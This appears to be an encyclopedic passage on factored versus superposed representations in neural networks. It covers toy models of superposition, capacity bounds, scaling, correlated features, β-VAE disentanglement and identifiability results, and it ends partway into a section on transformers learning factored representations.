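# Trade-offs between factored and superposed representations in neural networks

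## What factored and superposed codes are

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, the activations of its neurons, and its later layers can use only the information in those numbers. A factored code keeps the independent properties of the input apart, with colour in one set of neurons or directions and shape in another. A superposed code represents more properties than the layer has dimensions, so the directions that stand for them must overlap. The choice of code affects how many neurons a task needs and what kinds of error occur. It also matters for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs, because overlapping directions are much harder to find and name. A network can combine the two codes, although people often treat them as opposites.

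### Features, readouts and interference

A layer with d neurons produces d activations for each input, and together these make a vector h in a d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a dog's snout or the name of a particular famous person. Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of the word. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three and wrote with one of them in mind: a feature is something to which a large enough network would give a neuron of its own. Like much of the field, they also think of each feature as a direction in the space of activations. If feature i has direction wᵢ and strength xᵢ, then

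h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

with one term for each feature present. The strengths can depend on the input in a very nonlinear way. Only the step from strengths to activations is linear.

The simplest way for a later layer to get a feature back is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activations, perhaps followed by a threshold. Suppose all the directions have length 1 and the readout for feature i uses wᵢ itself as its weights. The result is

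wᵢ · h = xᵢ + Σ xⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ),

where the sum runs over every other feature j. The sum is interference, a false signal from other active features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. It vanishes if the directions are at right angles, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. With more features than that, some must overlap, and no cleverer choice of weights removes the interference for all of them at once.

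*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two neurons represent three features: red, green and blue. The three directions are 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −1/2. Pure red at strength 1 produces readouts of 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the others, and a ReLU, the common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero, removes the false signals. Red and green together produce 1/2, 1/2 and −1, which is still right about the colours present, though at half strength. When blue is added, the three directions cancel, so white has the same activations as black. Similarly, a dark red (red at 1/3, nothing else) has the same activations as a salmon pink (red at 1, green and blue at 2/3). The ambiguity disappears if no more than two features are ever active together.

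How much overlapping features interfere depends on sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. Sparse features interfere less because they are seldom active at the same time. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe superposition as a regime with far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Researchers often look for the feature directions in a trained network with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

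A factor is one of the independently varying parts that generate the data. It is a larger unit than a feature and may need several dimensions. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* illustrates the difference with a library in which each book has a genre and a language. Genre and language are two factors, but in models of superposition, the features are properties such as "is in English" and "is fantasy". A factor with four values therefore corresponds to four mutually exclusive features.

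### Four codes for sixteen objects

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described four ways for a group of on-off neurons to represent sixteen objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. Olah, a contributor to *Toy Models of Superposition*, reinterpreted these examples in an informal note, *Distributed Representations* (2023).

Thorpe's local code has sixteen neurons, one for each combination of colour and shape, such as a red triangle or a red square. His semi-local code has four colour neurons and four shape neurons, and a red triangle switches on one of each. The highly distributed code needs only four neurons, because four on-off units have sixteen possible patterns, one for each object. In the semi-distributed code, one group of neurons represents colours and another represents shapes, both as overlapping patterns. For example, neurons A and B firing together might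 mean green, and D and E together might mean square.

Olah argues that these codes involve two separate choices, which he calls composition and superposition, and that placing them on a single line from local to distributed, with more neurons active per object and fewer neurons overall, conflates the two. Composition concerns what the code represents. A joint code has a feature for each whole combination, such as "red triangle", so the number of features is the product of the factors' sizes, here 4 × 4. A factored code represents colours and shapes separately, so the number of features is the sum, 4 + 4. With ten factors of ten values each, a factored code has a hundred features and a joint code has ten billion. Superposition concerns only whether the directions for the features have to share neurons, whatever those features are. The two choices give four combinations, and each of Thorpe's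 codes corresponds to one.

| | Directions do not overlap | Directions overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint code** (whole combinations) | Local: 16 neurons | Highly distributed: 4 neurons |
| **Factored code** (separate colours and shapes) | Semi-local: 8 neurons | Semi-distributed: fewer than 8 neurons |

The semi-local and highly distributed codes both use fewer neurons than the local one, but they do so in different ways. Writers on distributed representations sometimes credit them with both generalising well and storing more features than there are neurons. Olah argues that generalisation comes from composition and the extra storage from superposition, and that the two compete for space in a layer, though sparse features let a network have some of each.

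### What a linear readout can select

Suppose one object is present at a time, and a neuron in the next layer should fire only for objects in a certain set. The neuron can only take a weighted sum of its inputs and apply a threshold. With a local code, it can select any set by giving positive weights to the objects in the set and negative weights to the others. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles.

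With the semi-local code, no neuron can respond to both the black circle and the white triangle but to neither the black triangle nor the white circle. An object's score is a weight for its colour plus a weight for its shape, so the two pairs have the same total score, the sum of the weights for black, white, circle and triangle. The scores of one pair therefore cannot both be above the threshold while the scores of the other pair are both below it. A neuron can still respond to any single colour or shape, any set of colours, a single object such as the red square (if the threshold is too high for red or square alone to reach), or "red or square". Those are probably the sets that a later layer would need most of the time, if colour and shape vary independently.

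The highly distributed code is more limited. A readout can still pick out any single object, but Olah notes that it cannot in general select a colour or a shape. A colour is a group of four objects, and there are 1,820 ways to choose four of the sixteen patterns. A thresholded sum can separate only 88 of these groups from the remaining patterns, so if patterns are assigned to objects at random, it will nearly always fail to select a given colour. (If two neurons encode colour and the other two encode shape, the code is factored.) Counting sets of every size, a readout can select all 65,536 from the local code, 6,902 from the semi-local code and 1,882 from the highly distributed code. The highly distributed code also has no pattern left for an object between the ones it already represents, such as a purple square with rounded corners.

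In the semi-distributed code, the score is still the sum of a colour part and a shape part, so the black circle and white triangle remain impossible. How much more the code loses depends on how tightly it packs the colours and the shapes.

These limits change when several objects can appear together. The local code can represent a red circle and a blue square at once without confusing them. The semi-local code shows that red, blue, circle and square are present, but not which color goes with which shape. In the highly distributed code, two patterns added together may look like a third object. Elhage and colleagues observe that a code that dense makes most sense when items never occur together.

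The local code also shows why the success of a linear readout, or probe, is weak evidence about which features make up a code. Researchers often train a probe to detect a property and, if it succeeds, conclude that the network represents that property. A probe for "red" would succeed perfectly on the local code by adding up the four neurons for red objects, even though the code has no feature for red, only separate features for red triangles, red squares and so on.

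### Rotated axes and polysemantic neurons

A code can look superposed when it is only rotated. Suppose two neurons hold two features, x and y, with (x + y)/√2 in one neuron and (x − y)/√2 in the other. Both neurons respond to both features, so neither can be labelled with a single feature. But the two directions are at right angles, so adding or subtracting the activations and dividing by √2 recovers x and y exactly. Elhage and colleagues point out that all codes with orthogonal directions are equivalent for a linear readout, even one in which every neuron helps represent every input. Olah treats rotation as a trivial sense of "distributed" because it leaves the geometry unchanged.

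In some layers, there is no reason to expect features to line up with individual coordinates. If you multiply the vectors that a language model assigns to words by an invertible matrix M, and multiply the weights that read them by the inverse of M, the network behaves exactly as before, though every coordinate now means something different. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has no privileged basis. A layer that applies an activation function to each neuron separately does have one, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

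Whether two feature directions are orthogonal depends on how angles are measured. *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, a set of lecture notes by Bau (2024), compares two explanations of why the directions of independent features are usually not orthogonal in real networks. Elhage and colleagues attribute this to crowding. Park, Choe and Veitch argue that the ordinary dot product is the wrong measure, and that independent concepts are orthogonal after a correction based on the covariance of the model's output vectors. Both could be partly right. Some change of coordinates can make any linearly independent directions orthogonal, but none can when there are more features than dimensions, so superposition is more than a matter of how angles are measured.

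Superposition is meant to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. Such neurons are common. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, in which the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that superposition implies polysemantic neurons, because there are fewer neurons than features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, for several reasons, of which rotation is only one.

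Chance can also cause a neuron to represent more than one feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks that have at least one neuron available per feature. Random starting weights can put two features on the same neuron, and noise, or a training penalty that favours sparse activity, can then keep them there. Correlation can have the same effect, if two features usually occur together and representing them with a single neuron takes fewer resources. Some computations also mix features. A natural way to multiply x by y with a layer of ReLU neurons is to approximate (x + y)² and (x − y)² and take the difference, which is 4xy. Neurons in such a network respond to both x and y, even if there are enough neurons to represent the two features separately.

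It is unclear how often these other causes operate in large models. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives no demonstration of one in a real model and suggests that superposition probably explains a substantial share of the cases. The survey credits Lecomte and colleagues with observing the chance mechanism in both stylised and trained models. Proving superposition takes more than a list of neurons with several labels each, because such a list does not establish how many features there are or how their directions lie. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* requires directions that are not orthogonal and features that a stated decoder can recover. A layer is shown to hold more features than its width only if the number of recoverable features exceeds the number of neurons.

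### Where the two ideas come from

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter that helped found modern neural network research, described both strategies under one name. It defined a local representation as one that uses one computing element per entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over many elements, and each element helps to represent many entities. One example is a factored code for the position of a dot, with one group of units for its x-coordinate and another for its y-coordinate. The chapter showed that weighted connections from those units cannot produce a response to (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) but not to (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁), the same obstacle as with the black circle and the white triangle. The proposed remedy was conjunctive coding, in which units stand for combinations. Another scheme, coarse coding, covers the plane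 with large overlapping zones, one unit to a zone, and locates the dot by which zones are active. It represents positions accurately with few units but fails if many dots are close together, so it needs sparse features, as superposition does.

Hinton and colleagues also used the word "interference", but they viewed the effect less negatively than later writers. A network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will raise its estimate that gorillas do too, because the patterns for the two apes overlap. They called this effect generalisation when it helps and interference when the items are unrelated. Orthogonal patterns would prevent interference, but they would also prevent generalisation.

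Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, argued that the terms "local" and "distributed" describe neural codes poorly and called for a better taxonomy. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, treats superposition as one subtype of distributed representation, which fits Olah's division.

The other source of the idea is *Representation Learning* (2012), a review in which Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent called for representations that disentangle the factors of variation, such as an object and the shadow it casts. They distinguished disentangling, which should keep as much information as is practical and separate it by factor, from making a representation invariant, which discards whatever does not matter for the task. *Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016) gives the example of a video of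 a room in which someone flips the light switch. Only one number changes in a code with a separate entry for the lights, while every number changes in a code made of raw pixels. A disentangled code, in the usual strict sense, is a factored code in which each factor has its own neuron or its own orthogonal subspace.

Work on disentangling has mostly assumed a handful of factors that are nearly always present, such as lighting and pose, whereas work on superposition assumes a great many features that are nearly always absent. Elhage and colleagues suggest that such rare features may explain why disentangling has proved difficult. On their account, if thousands of these features matter a good deal together, though little individually, a generative model does better by superposing them, and a method that looks for a few clean axes will not find them.

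The example of sixteen coloured shapes is too small to show which description fits real networks. It leaves open how many features a layer of a given width can hold before interference spoils the readout, when ordinary training produces a factored code and when an overlapping one, and whether a network can compute with overlapping features or only store them. Other open questions are more practical. We need to know whether SAEs recover the directions a network uses, whether anyone can measure a network that lies between the cells of the table, and how each code affects robustness, generalisation to unseen combinations and the handling of scenes with several objects. If overlap does more harm than good, we also need to know how to build networks with less of it.

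## How many features a layer can hold

The maximum number of features a layer of d neurons can hold depends mainly on how many are active at the same time, but also on how accurately the next layer must read them and what kind of decoder it can apply.

### Counting patterns

Olah considers a layer of d on-off neurons, which has 2ᵈ possible patterns. If n features can combine freely, they produce 2ⁿ combinations, and each combination needs its own pattern, so the layer can hold at most d features. If only one item occurs at a time, each item needs just one pattern, so the layer can hold 2ᵈ items. Olah describes composition and superposition as two ways of using the same exponentially many patterns.

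Most real features probably lie between these extremes, with several active at once but never more than a small fraction of the total. Suppose a layer must represent a thousand features, of which at most three are active at once. There are 166,667,501 possible combinations, including the empty one, and 28 on-off neurons are enough to give each its own pattern. The layer would need a thousand neurons if the features combined freely, and ten if only one were ever active at a time. Combinations that hardly ever occur leave what Olah calls "holes" in the space of patterns, which the layer can use for other features.

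This count shows only that enough patterns exist, and decoding them might take an enormous lookup table. With real-valued activations, counting gives no limit, because a single number of unlimited precision could store any amount of information. A useful limit therefore has to specify the decoder, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sorts the theoretical results by decoder.

### What a decoder can recover

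Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a long, mostly zero list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them. Applied to features, its classic result is that if at most k of n features are active, about k log(n/k) dimensions are enough to recover every feature's strength exactly, provided the directions are suitable (random ones usually are). Of all the sets of strengths that would produce the observed activations, the decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Finding that set means solving an optimisation problem, which is much more than one layer of a network can do in a single step.

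In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied how wide a layer must be for a simpler decoder to read every feature linearly. They proved that when k of n features are active, about k² log n dimensions are enough and at least about (k²/log k) log(n/k) are necessary. The required width therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, whereas in compressed sensing it grows roughly in proportion to that number. Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout makes little difference.

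To prove that k² log n dimensions are enough, we can set each entry of each direction to +1/√d or −1/√d at random. Every direction then has length 1, and the dot product of any two is an average of d random signs, which is very likely to be close to zero. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, k active features with strengths of at most 1 can produce a false signal of at most ε. For example, a million directions with all overlaps below 0.1 fit into about 5,500 dimensions. If the features are binary and at most five are active, every active feature reads above 0.6 and every inactive one below 0.5, so a threshold between the two values separates them correctly. Doubling the width to about 11,000 dimensions allows a trillion features.

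Growth this fast requires k, the number of features active at once, to stay fixed as n increases, so each feature must become rarer. If each feature instead has a fixed probability p of being active, k is about pn, which grows with n. Elhage and colleagues substituted this into the compressed-sensing bound and found that the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to d. Each dimension can still support more features if they are sparser.

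Garg and colleagues also showed that a linear readout can work without nearly orthogonal feature directions, as long as the readout weights for each feature are nearly orthogonal to the directions of the others. The directions for "cat" and "happy" could be close together, and a readout for "cat" would still be exact if its weights were at right angles to the "happy" direction. In an extreme construction, the readout works even though all the feature directions are nearly parallel, but this requires long vectors. If the directions and readout weights all have lengths close to 1, interference is low only when the directions of different features are nearly orthogonal.

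These results guarantee recovery for every possible combination of k features. Training asks for less, since a network only has to keep its average error low and can fail on combinations that seldom occur. (In another respect it asks for more, because computing new features from overlapping ones can take more width than storing them.)

### The toy model

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues shows what training does with this freedom. Its input x is a synthetic list of n feature strengths, so the true features are known. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d activations and then tries to reconstruct it:

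h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W has one column for each feature, which is that feature's direction wᵢ, and the readout uses the same directions. The bias b shifts each readout up or down before the ReLU. Training minimises the average of

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i costs.

Without the ReLU, the network never gains from overlap, so it represents the d most important features at right angles and ignores the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues compressed five features of unequal importance into two neurons. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon.

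The ReLU makes such a difference because it removes the error from some interference. Representing another feature lowers the loss, but its overlap with existing features raises it. In a linear network, positive and negative false signals of the same size add equally to the loss. A ReLU turns negative false signals into zero, which is the correct output for an inactive feature. A slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive ones too, and longer feature directions can make up for the signal lost to the bias. Most of the remaining loss from interference comes from inputs with several active features, so it falls as sparsity rises.

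### Three features in two dimensions

A small example with three binary features shows when each representation is better. The features are equally important, and each is active with probability p, independently of the others. Their directions are 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, as with the red, green and blue above, and the bias is zero.

As before, the network reconstructs a single active feature exactly. Two active features each read 0.5, which gives a squared error of 2 × 0.5² = 0.5, and three cancel, which gives a squared error of 3. Two features are active with probability 3p²(1 − p) and all three with probability p³, so the expected error is

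0.5 × 3p²(1 − p) + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³.

The alternative without overlap gives two features a dimension each and drops the third. The best guess for the missing feature is then its mean, p, and the expected squared error is its variance, p(1 − p). Overlap wins when

1.5p² + 1.5p³ < p(1 − p),

which simplifies to (3p − 1)(p + 2) < 0 and therefore to p < 1/3. At p = 0.05, the overlapping code has an expected error of about 0.004 and the other code about 0.048, twelve times as much.

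A third option gives one feature its own dimension and places the other two in opposite directions along the second dimension. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works through such a pair. The pair fails only when both of its features are active, because they cancel and both read 0, so the expected error is 2p². All three options have the same expected error at p = 1/3. The triangle is best when p is smaller, and dropping a feature is best when p is larger.

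The opposite pair also shows how much the recovery of features depends on the decoder. A ReLU decoder leaves a share p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance unexplained, which approaches zero as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder leaves half unexplained however rare the features are. A researcher who used only a linear probe could wrongly conclude that the network had hardly represented either feature.

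### Phase changes and geometric arrangements

The toy model has similar crossing points, which Elhage and colleagues call phase changes. They trained networks with two features and one neuron, varying the importance of the second feature relative to the first from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that a feature was active from 1 to 0.01. The network ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or placed it opposite the first. Each arrangement has its own loss, and the best arrangement changes abruptly where two losses cross.

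In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the same case exactly without the bias. He found that some transitions are gradual, and he found another solution, in which two frequent and important features have almost the same direction. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated the experiments and obtained quite different phase diagrams with other activation functions, so the exact boundaries are specific to this model. Training also doesn't always find the best arrangement. With a two-dimensional layer, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

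To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, they defined its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and one that the network ignores scores 0. In the triangle, each feature scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The scores of all the features can't add up to more than d, so they work like shares of a fixed budget.

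The team then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 neurons at many levels of sparsity. As the features became sparser, the shares clustered at a few fractions instead of shrinking smoothly. Each fraction corresponds to a geometric arrangement.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
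| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Opposite pairs were the best solution over a wide range of sparsity. Most of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another would spread out over a sphere. The resemblance makes sense because features of equal length and importance interfere less when they are farther apart.

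Larger sets of features split into small groups. Five features in three dimensions, for example, form a triangle in a plane and an opposite pair on the line perpendicular to it. Features interfere only with others in their group, so the layer is superposed within groups and orthogonal between them. A mixture of factored and superposed codes would have the same geometry, although the groups here don't correspond to factors because the features are interchangeable.

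Differences in how often features occur distort these shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon rarer, the other four moved towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two opposite pairs, with the fifth feature left out. They suspect that the geometry is at least partly peculiar to the toy model, and think superposition itself is more likely to carry over to real networks. Preliminary evidence suggests that superposition also makes a network easier to fool with small changes to its input, and this effect may carry over too.

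### Weak and strong superposition

Researchers can also use the toy model to study how much a wider layer helps. The loss of language models falls roughly as a power of their size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposed that superposition explains much of this pattern.

Liu and colleagues gave the features different frequencies instead of different importances. In most experiments, the i-th most common feature appeared with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α meant a steeper drop from common to rare features. They controlled superposition with weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This removes features that contribute little to the loss and leaves only the most frequent ones, which they call weak superposition. They also reversed the process with a term that pushes every feature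 direction towards length 1. Nearly all the features then remained and overlapped, which they call strong superposition.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes mostly from the features that the network leaves out, and it is proportional to their total frequency. Widening the layer lets it represent the next most common features, so the benefit depends on how common they are. The loss follows a power law only if the frequencies do. If they follow the one above with α greater than 1, the loss falls approximately as 1/d^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width would lower the loss by only about 13%.

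Under strong superposition, the network leaves nothing out, and the loss comes from overlap. Geometry sets a minimum for that overlap. Among n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, at least one pair must have a dot product of at least

√((n − d)/(d(n − 1)))

in absolute value, which is close to 1/√d when n is much larger than d. The loss depends on squared errors, so it falls roughly as 1/d, and doubling the width halves it. The frequencies of the features hardly matter unless they are very uneven. At the same width, the networks with stronger superposition also had lower losses.

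The exception arises because only about d²/2 directions can keep their overlaps this small. In the trained networks, the most frequent features came close to this arrangement, while rarer ones overlapped more. When α was above about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/d, with an exponent near 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues can explain both extremes but haven't derived the transition between them.

They then studied four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token (a word or piece of a word) as a feature and took its direction from the language model head, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for every token. A model has more than fifty thousand tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions. The heads showed strong superposition, and the mean squared overlap between tokens fell roughly as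 1/d. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/d^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred α = 0.88 ± 0.06 from the published scaling law for Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model.

These exponents are close to the predicted value of 1, but the match doesn't establish the cause. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so the overlaps in the heads show that the tokens are crowded but don't show that training arranged them well. Tokens are also only a stand-in for the features inside a model. Wider models in these families are usually deeper too, so a curve fitted to width includes any effect of the extra depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth must matter and assume that its contribution has a similar size. They also don't know why language models end up with strong superposition without any term that lengthens the directions. One possible reason is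 that d²/2 exceeds the number of tokens, which leaves room for nearly orthogonal directions. A width of 1,000, for example, has room for about half a million such directions.

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies how the loss falls during training instead of with width. In its baseline without superposition, the rate again depends on the statistics of the data, including how quickly frequency and importance fall off across features.

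### Correlated features

So far the features have been independent, which real features seldom are. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models on features that always occur together and on features that never do. Features that occur together ended up orthogonal when there was room. With less room they lay side by side, and when they were also frequent they merged into a single direction that represented their sum. Features that never occur together ended up in opposite directions. In a larger model with two sets of ten correlated features and ten neurons, the directions within each set were nearly orthogonal, and the overlap was between directions from different sets.

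This suggests how a network might represent factors such as colour and shape. Every object has both, so colour features often occur with shape features and would tend to be at right angles to them. A single object can't be both red and green, so colour features would overlap with one another. The result would resemble Thorpe's semi-distributed code. However, the experiments used abstract features rather than real factors.

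In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy model on data with correlations from real text. The model had to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage from Wikipedia. They found that interference can help. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, and their directions overlap positively, so the presence of "December" raises the readout for "Christmas". The ReLU and a negative bias usually prevent a false positive when "Christmas" is absent.

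The network reconstructed the word "Beatles" partly from its context. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network could hardly reconstruct it. In real passages, the network explained more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. Using context this way saves space, but it makes the readout least reliable for unusual combinations of words.

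Related words formed clusters, and the months formed a circle, because January appears with December and February more often than with August. Researchers have found similar clusters and circles in real language models. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the months, although no two of their directions were orthogonal. Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, but in the usual toy model the decoder needs a ReLU to remove interference. Both kinds of superposition appeared in a model with 800 neurons, where a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to a modest standard and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder.

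Weight decay made the clusters stronger, whereas Liu and colleagues used it to weaken superposition. The difference probably comes from the data. If features are independent, each one needs a direction of length about 1, and dropping the rare features shrinks the weights with the least increase in error. If features are correlated, a network can instead keep only the main patterns of co-occurrence. The squared lengths of all n directions then add up to d instead of n, so many features can share the space with short directions. Liu and colleagues count a feature as represented only if its direction is longer than 1/2, and at most 4d features could meet that threshold. Their measure could therefore miss much of this kind of overlap.

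Correlations also make the arrangement more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares ten separately trained networks in each of several settings. With six classes in two dimensions, the average correlation between different networks' patterns of overlap was 0.18 when the classes were uncorrelated and 0.92 when they were all correlated. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which occurs because the concepts are related.

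But a regular arrangement doesn't always mean that many features are sharing a space. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to output the direction from one American city to another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. The cities' activations contained a map of the country, although no pair of cities occurred more often than any other. When the researchers kept only the activation directions that encoded the two coordinates, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed those directions, it fell to 22%. The network was mostly using two numbers, which together make up a single factor, location, so counting each city as a feature would overstate how many features share the space.

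## When training produces factored codes

The toy models above are given their features and only have to fit them into a layer. A network that learns from images or text must first find the factors, which aren't labeled in the data. In the 2010s, researchers who wanted factored codes often tried to force them with special training objectives. Researchers have since studied what kind of code ordinary training produces, and two recent papers reach nearly opposite conclusions.

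### Forcing factors apart

The best-known attempt to produce factored codes started from the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called latents, and reconstructs the image from them. Each latent is a noisy channel, because the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for it, and the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution with those values.

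Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, added a single number, β, to the VAE's objective. For an image x with latents z, training maximises the average of

log p(x | z) − β · D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original image, so it rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second term, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares q(z | x), the encoder's distribution for this image, with p(z), a fixed distribution in which the latents are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one latent, the divergence is

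½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1),

which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A latent with those values for every image carries no information. To carry some, it needs a mean that varies between images or less noise, and both raise the penalty. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, therefore treat the second term as an upper limit on how much information the latents transmit. The factor β sets the price of that information. A β of 1 gives the ordinary VAE, while Higgins and colleagues used values from 5 for images of chairs to 250 for photographs of celebrities. A high price also makes the reconstructions lose fine detail.

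Noise makes the decoder confuse images that have similar latents. This adds least to the reconstruction error when those images look alike, so a high β favours codes that give similar images similar latents. Burgess and colleagues demonstrated this with pictures of a single blurred spot in different positions. The ordinary VAE spread the spot's two coordinates over four latents, and in places a tiny change to one latent made the spot jump. With β at 150, the network used two latents, and small changes to them moved the spot smoothly.

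This doesn't yet explain why each latent should line up with one factor, because rotating the latents would keep the same images close together. Burgess and colleagues suggest that the noise explains the alignment. The encoder can choose a different noise level for each latent but can't correlate the noise in different latents. Suppose accurate reconstruction needs a noise variance of 0.01 for position but tolerates 0.25 for size. With one latent for each factor, the encoder can use exactly those variances. If each latent mixes the two factors equally, both latents need a variance of 0.01 to keep position accurate, and the code transmits size more precisely than reconstruction requires. By the formula above, mixing raises the penalty by about 1.5. The difference disappears if both factors need the same precision.

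To test part of this account, Burgess and colleagues gave a simplified model the true factors of some white shapes and made it divide a limited capacity among them. With 3.1 nats of capacity (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the model reproduced only the shape's position. It also reproduced size at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. The factors therefore differ in how much they help reconstruction, but this model never had to separate them from pixels.

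### Why independence is not enough

Latents can be statistically independent without matching the factors that generated the data. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is unavoidable without further assumptions. Suppose images are generated from two independent factors, x and y, that both follow the standard normal distribution. The rotated factors (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, so either pair could have generated the same images. A method that uses only the images cannot tell which pair is the true one, and latents that match one pair mix up the other.

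The example is easy because the normal distribution looks the same from every angle, but the theorem covers any two or more independent factors with continuous values. The proof converts each value to its percentile, then to the value at that percentile of a normal distribution. It then rotates the result so that every new coordinate depends on every old one, and reverses the two conversions. The new factors have exactly the same distribution as the originals, yet changing any original factor changes every new one. Infinitely many rotations work, so the data are compatible with infinitely many sets of factors.

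Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of disentangling in practice. A method can succeed if its assumptions about the model favour certain solutions and the structure of the data makes those solutions the right ones. The β-VAE relies on both kinds of assumption. Its noise is independent across latents, and its latents line up with the factors only if the factors need different precision.

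Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test how well such assumptions work. They compared six methods, including the β-VAE, on seven image datasets, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed, so a lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

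They also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and similar measures had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Settings chosen because they scored well on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time when only the seed changed. When both the dataset and the metric changed, this fell to 54.9%, barely better than chance. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that a representation can count as disentangled under one metric but not another.

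All these methods learned from separate images. Locatello and colleagues suggested that temporal data might be more promising, since a sequence also shows how the factors change. Language models learn from sequences, and their training has no term that rewards independent latents.

### Predicting a process with several parts

In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues studied what a network has to represent to predict the next token. They trained transformers on data generated by hidden processes with a known structure.

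Consider a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. The best possible predictor needs the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. The list of these probabilities is the predictive vector η. When token x arrives, the new vector is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

The entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ in row s and column s′ is the probability that a process in state s emits x and moves to state s′. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, and dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1** makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Two contexts with the same predictive vector lead to the same predictions about all future tokens. (Shai and colleagues also allow processes whose vectors and matrices don't consist of probabilities, but the update rule is the same.)

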